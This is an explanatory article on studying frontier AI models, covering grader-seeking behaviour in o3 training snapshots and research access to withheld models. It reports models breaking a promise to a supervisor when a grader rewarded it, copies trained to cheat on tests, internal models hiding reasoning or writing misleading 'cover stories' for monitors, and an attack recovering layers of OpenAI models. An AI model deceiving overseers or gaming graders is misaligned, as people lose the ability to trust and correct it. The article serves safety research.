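OpenAI supplied four snapshots of o3 from a training run meant to improve its abilities, with no safety training. Researchers retrained 36 copies of each snapshot, one for each combination of three coding style habits, two directions, and the six possible pairings of graders, users, OpenAI's leadership and invented European laws. On average across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as o3's training went on. Results for pairings without the grader changed much less. The trend toward the grader was strong on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

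The researchers then tested a choice with moral stakes. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, but only 9% of the time when they described the reverse. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. By the formula above, the gap grew from about 0.7 in the early snapshot to 4.2 in the late one.

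The late snapshot had already broken its promise at nearly the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the striking change was that it mostly kept its word once it believed the grader cared about honesty. This raises a worry about good behaviour in tests, since a model that is honest because it expects a reward may stop when it expects none. The result doesn't show how often the released o3 lied to its users, because OpenAI gave that version safety training.

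An outside group could use the same method on other models. Højmark and colleagues tested it on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and on a copy that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred coding habit was 33 percentage points for the original and 86 for the cheating copy. The shift was 2 points for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and 15 for its cheating copy.

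But the finding about o3 required training snapshots of the model from inside a frontier company, OpenAI. OpenAI never published o3's weights, and using the finished model through its website would not have shown how it changed during training. Nobody else can repeat that part of the study without OpenAI's permission. The study also appeared more than a year after o3's release, when OpenAI already had much stronger models.

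Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic finding that required access to a model's internals while it was still being trained. Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's activations and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

### If the strongest models stay inside

Mills (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates described arguments over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use and whether to train them at all. They said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story"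 for the people monitoring them.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. Employees and automated agents would still use an internal model, possibly to help build the next one.

Withholding a dangerous model could protect the public, but it would also leave most safety researchers studying weaker ones. They would still have older releases, open-weight models and any limited products the companies chose to sell, perhaps for science or mathematics. They could not use these to find out whether the strongest models mislead their monitors. More public computing power would not give universities access to the withheld models.

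A company can prove some things about a secret model's work without sharing the model. When an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, other people could check the proof. But to check a claim that the model is honest, they would need to run their own tests on it, and preferably look at its activations and earlier versions. METR and government institutes have negotiated some access of this kind, but most university researchers have no such agreement.

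Besiroglu and colleagues recommend structured access, which lets approved outsiders study a model while the company keeps control of it. NDIF users can already examine a model's activations without downloading its weights. A company could offer something similar for a closed model and limit what each experiment returns.

Companies would have good reason to worry about leaks. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the entire final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20, using only the answers and probabilities that OpenAI's service returned to ordinary customers. Access to activations could reveal much more. Companies can reduce that risk by having researchers work on the company's own systems, as Anthropic did with six METR employees, but this helps only the few people they invite.
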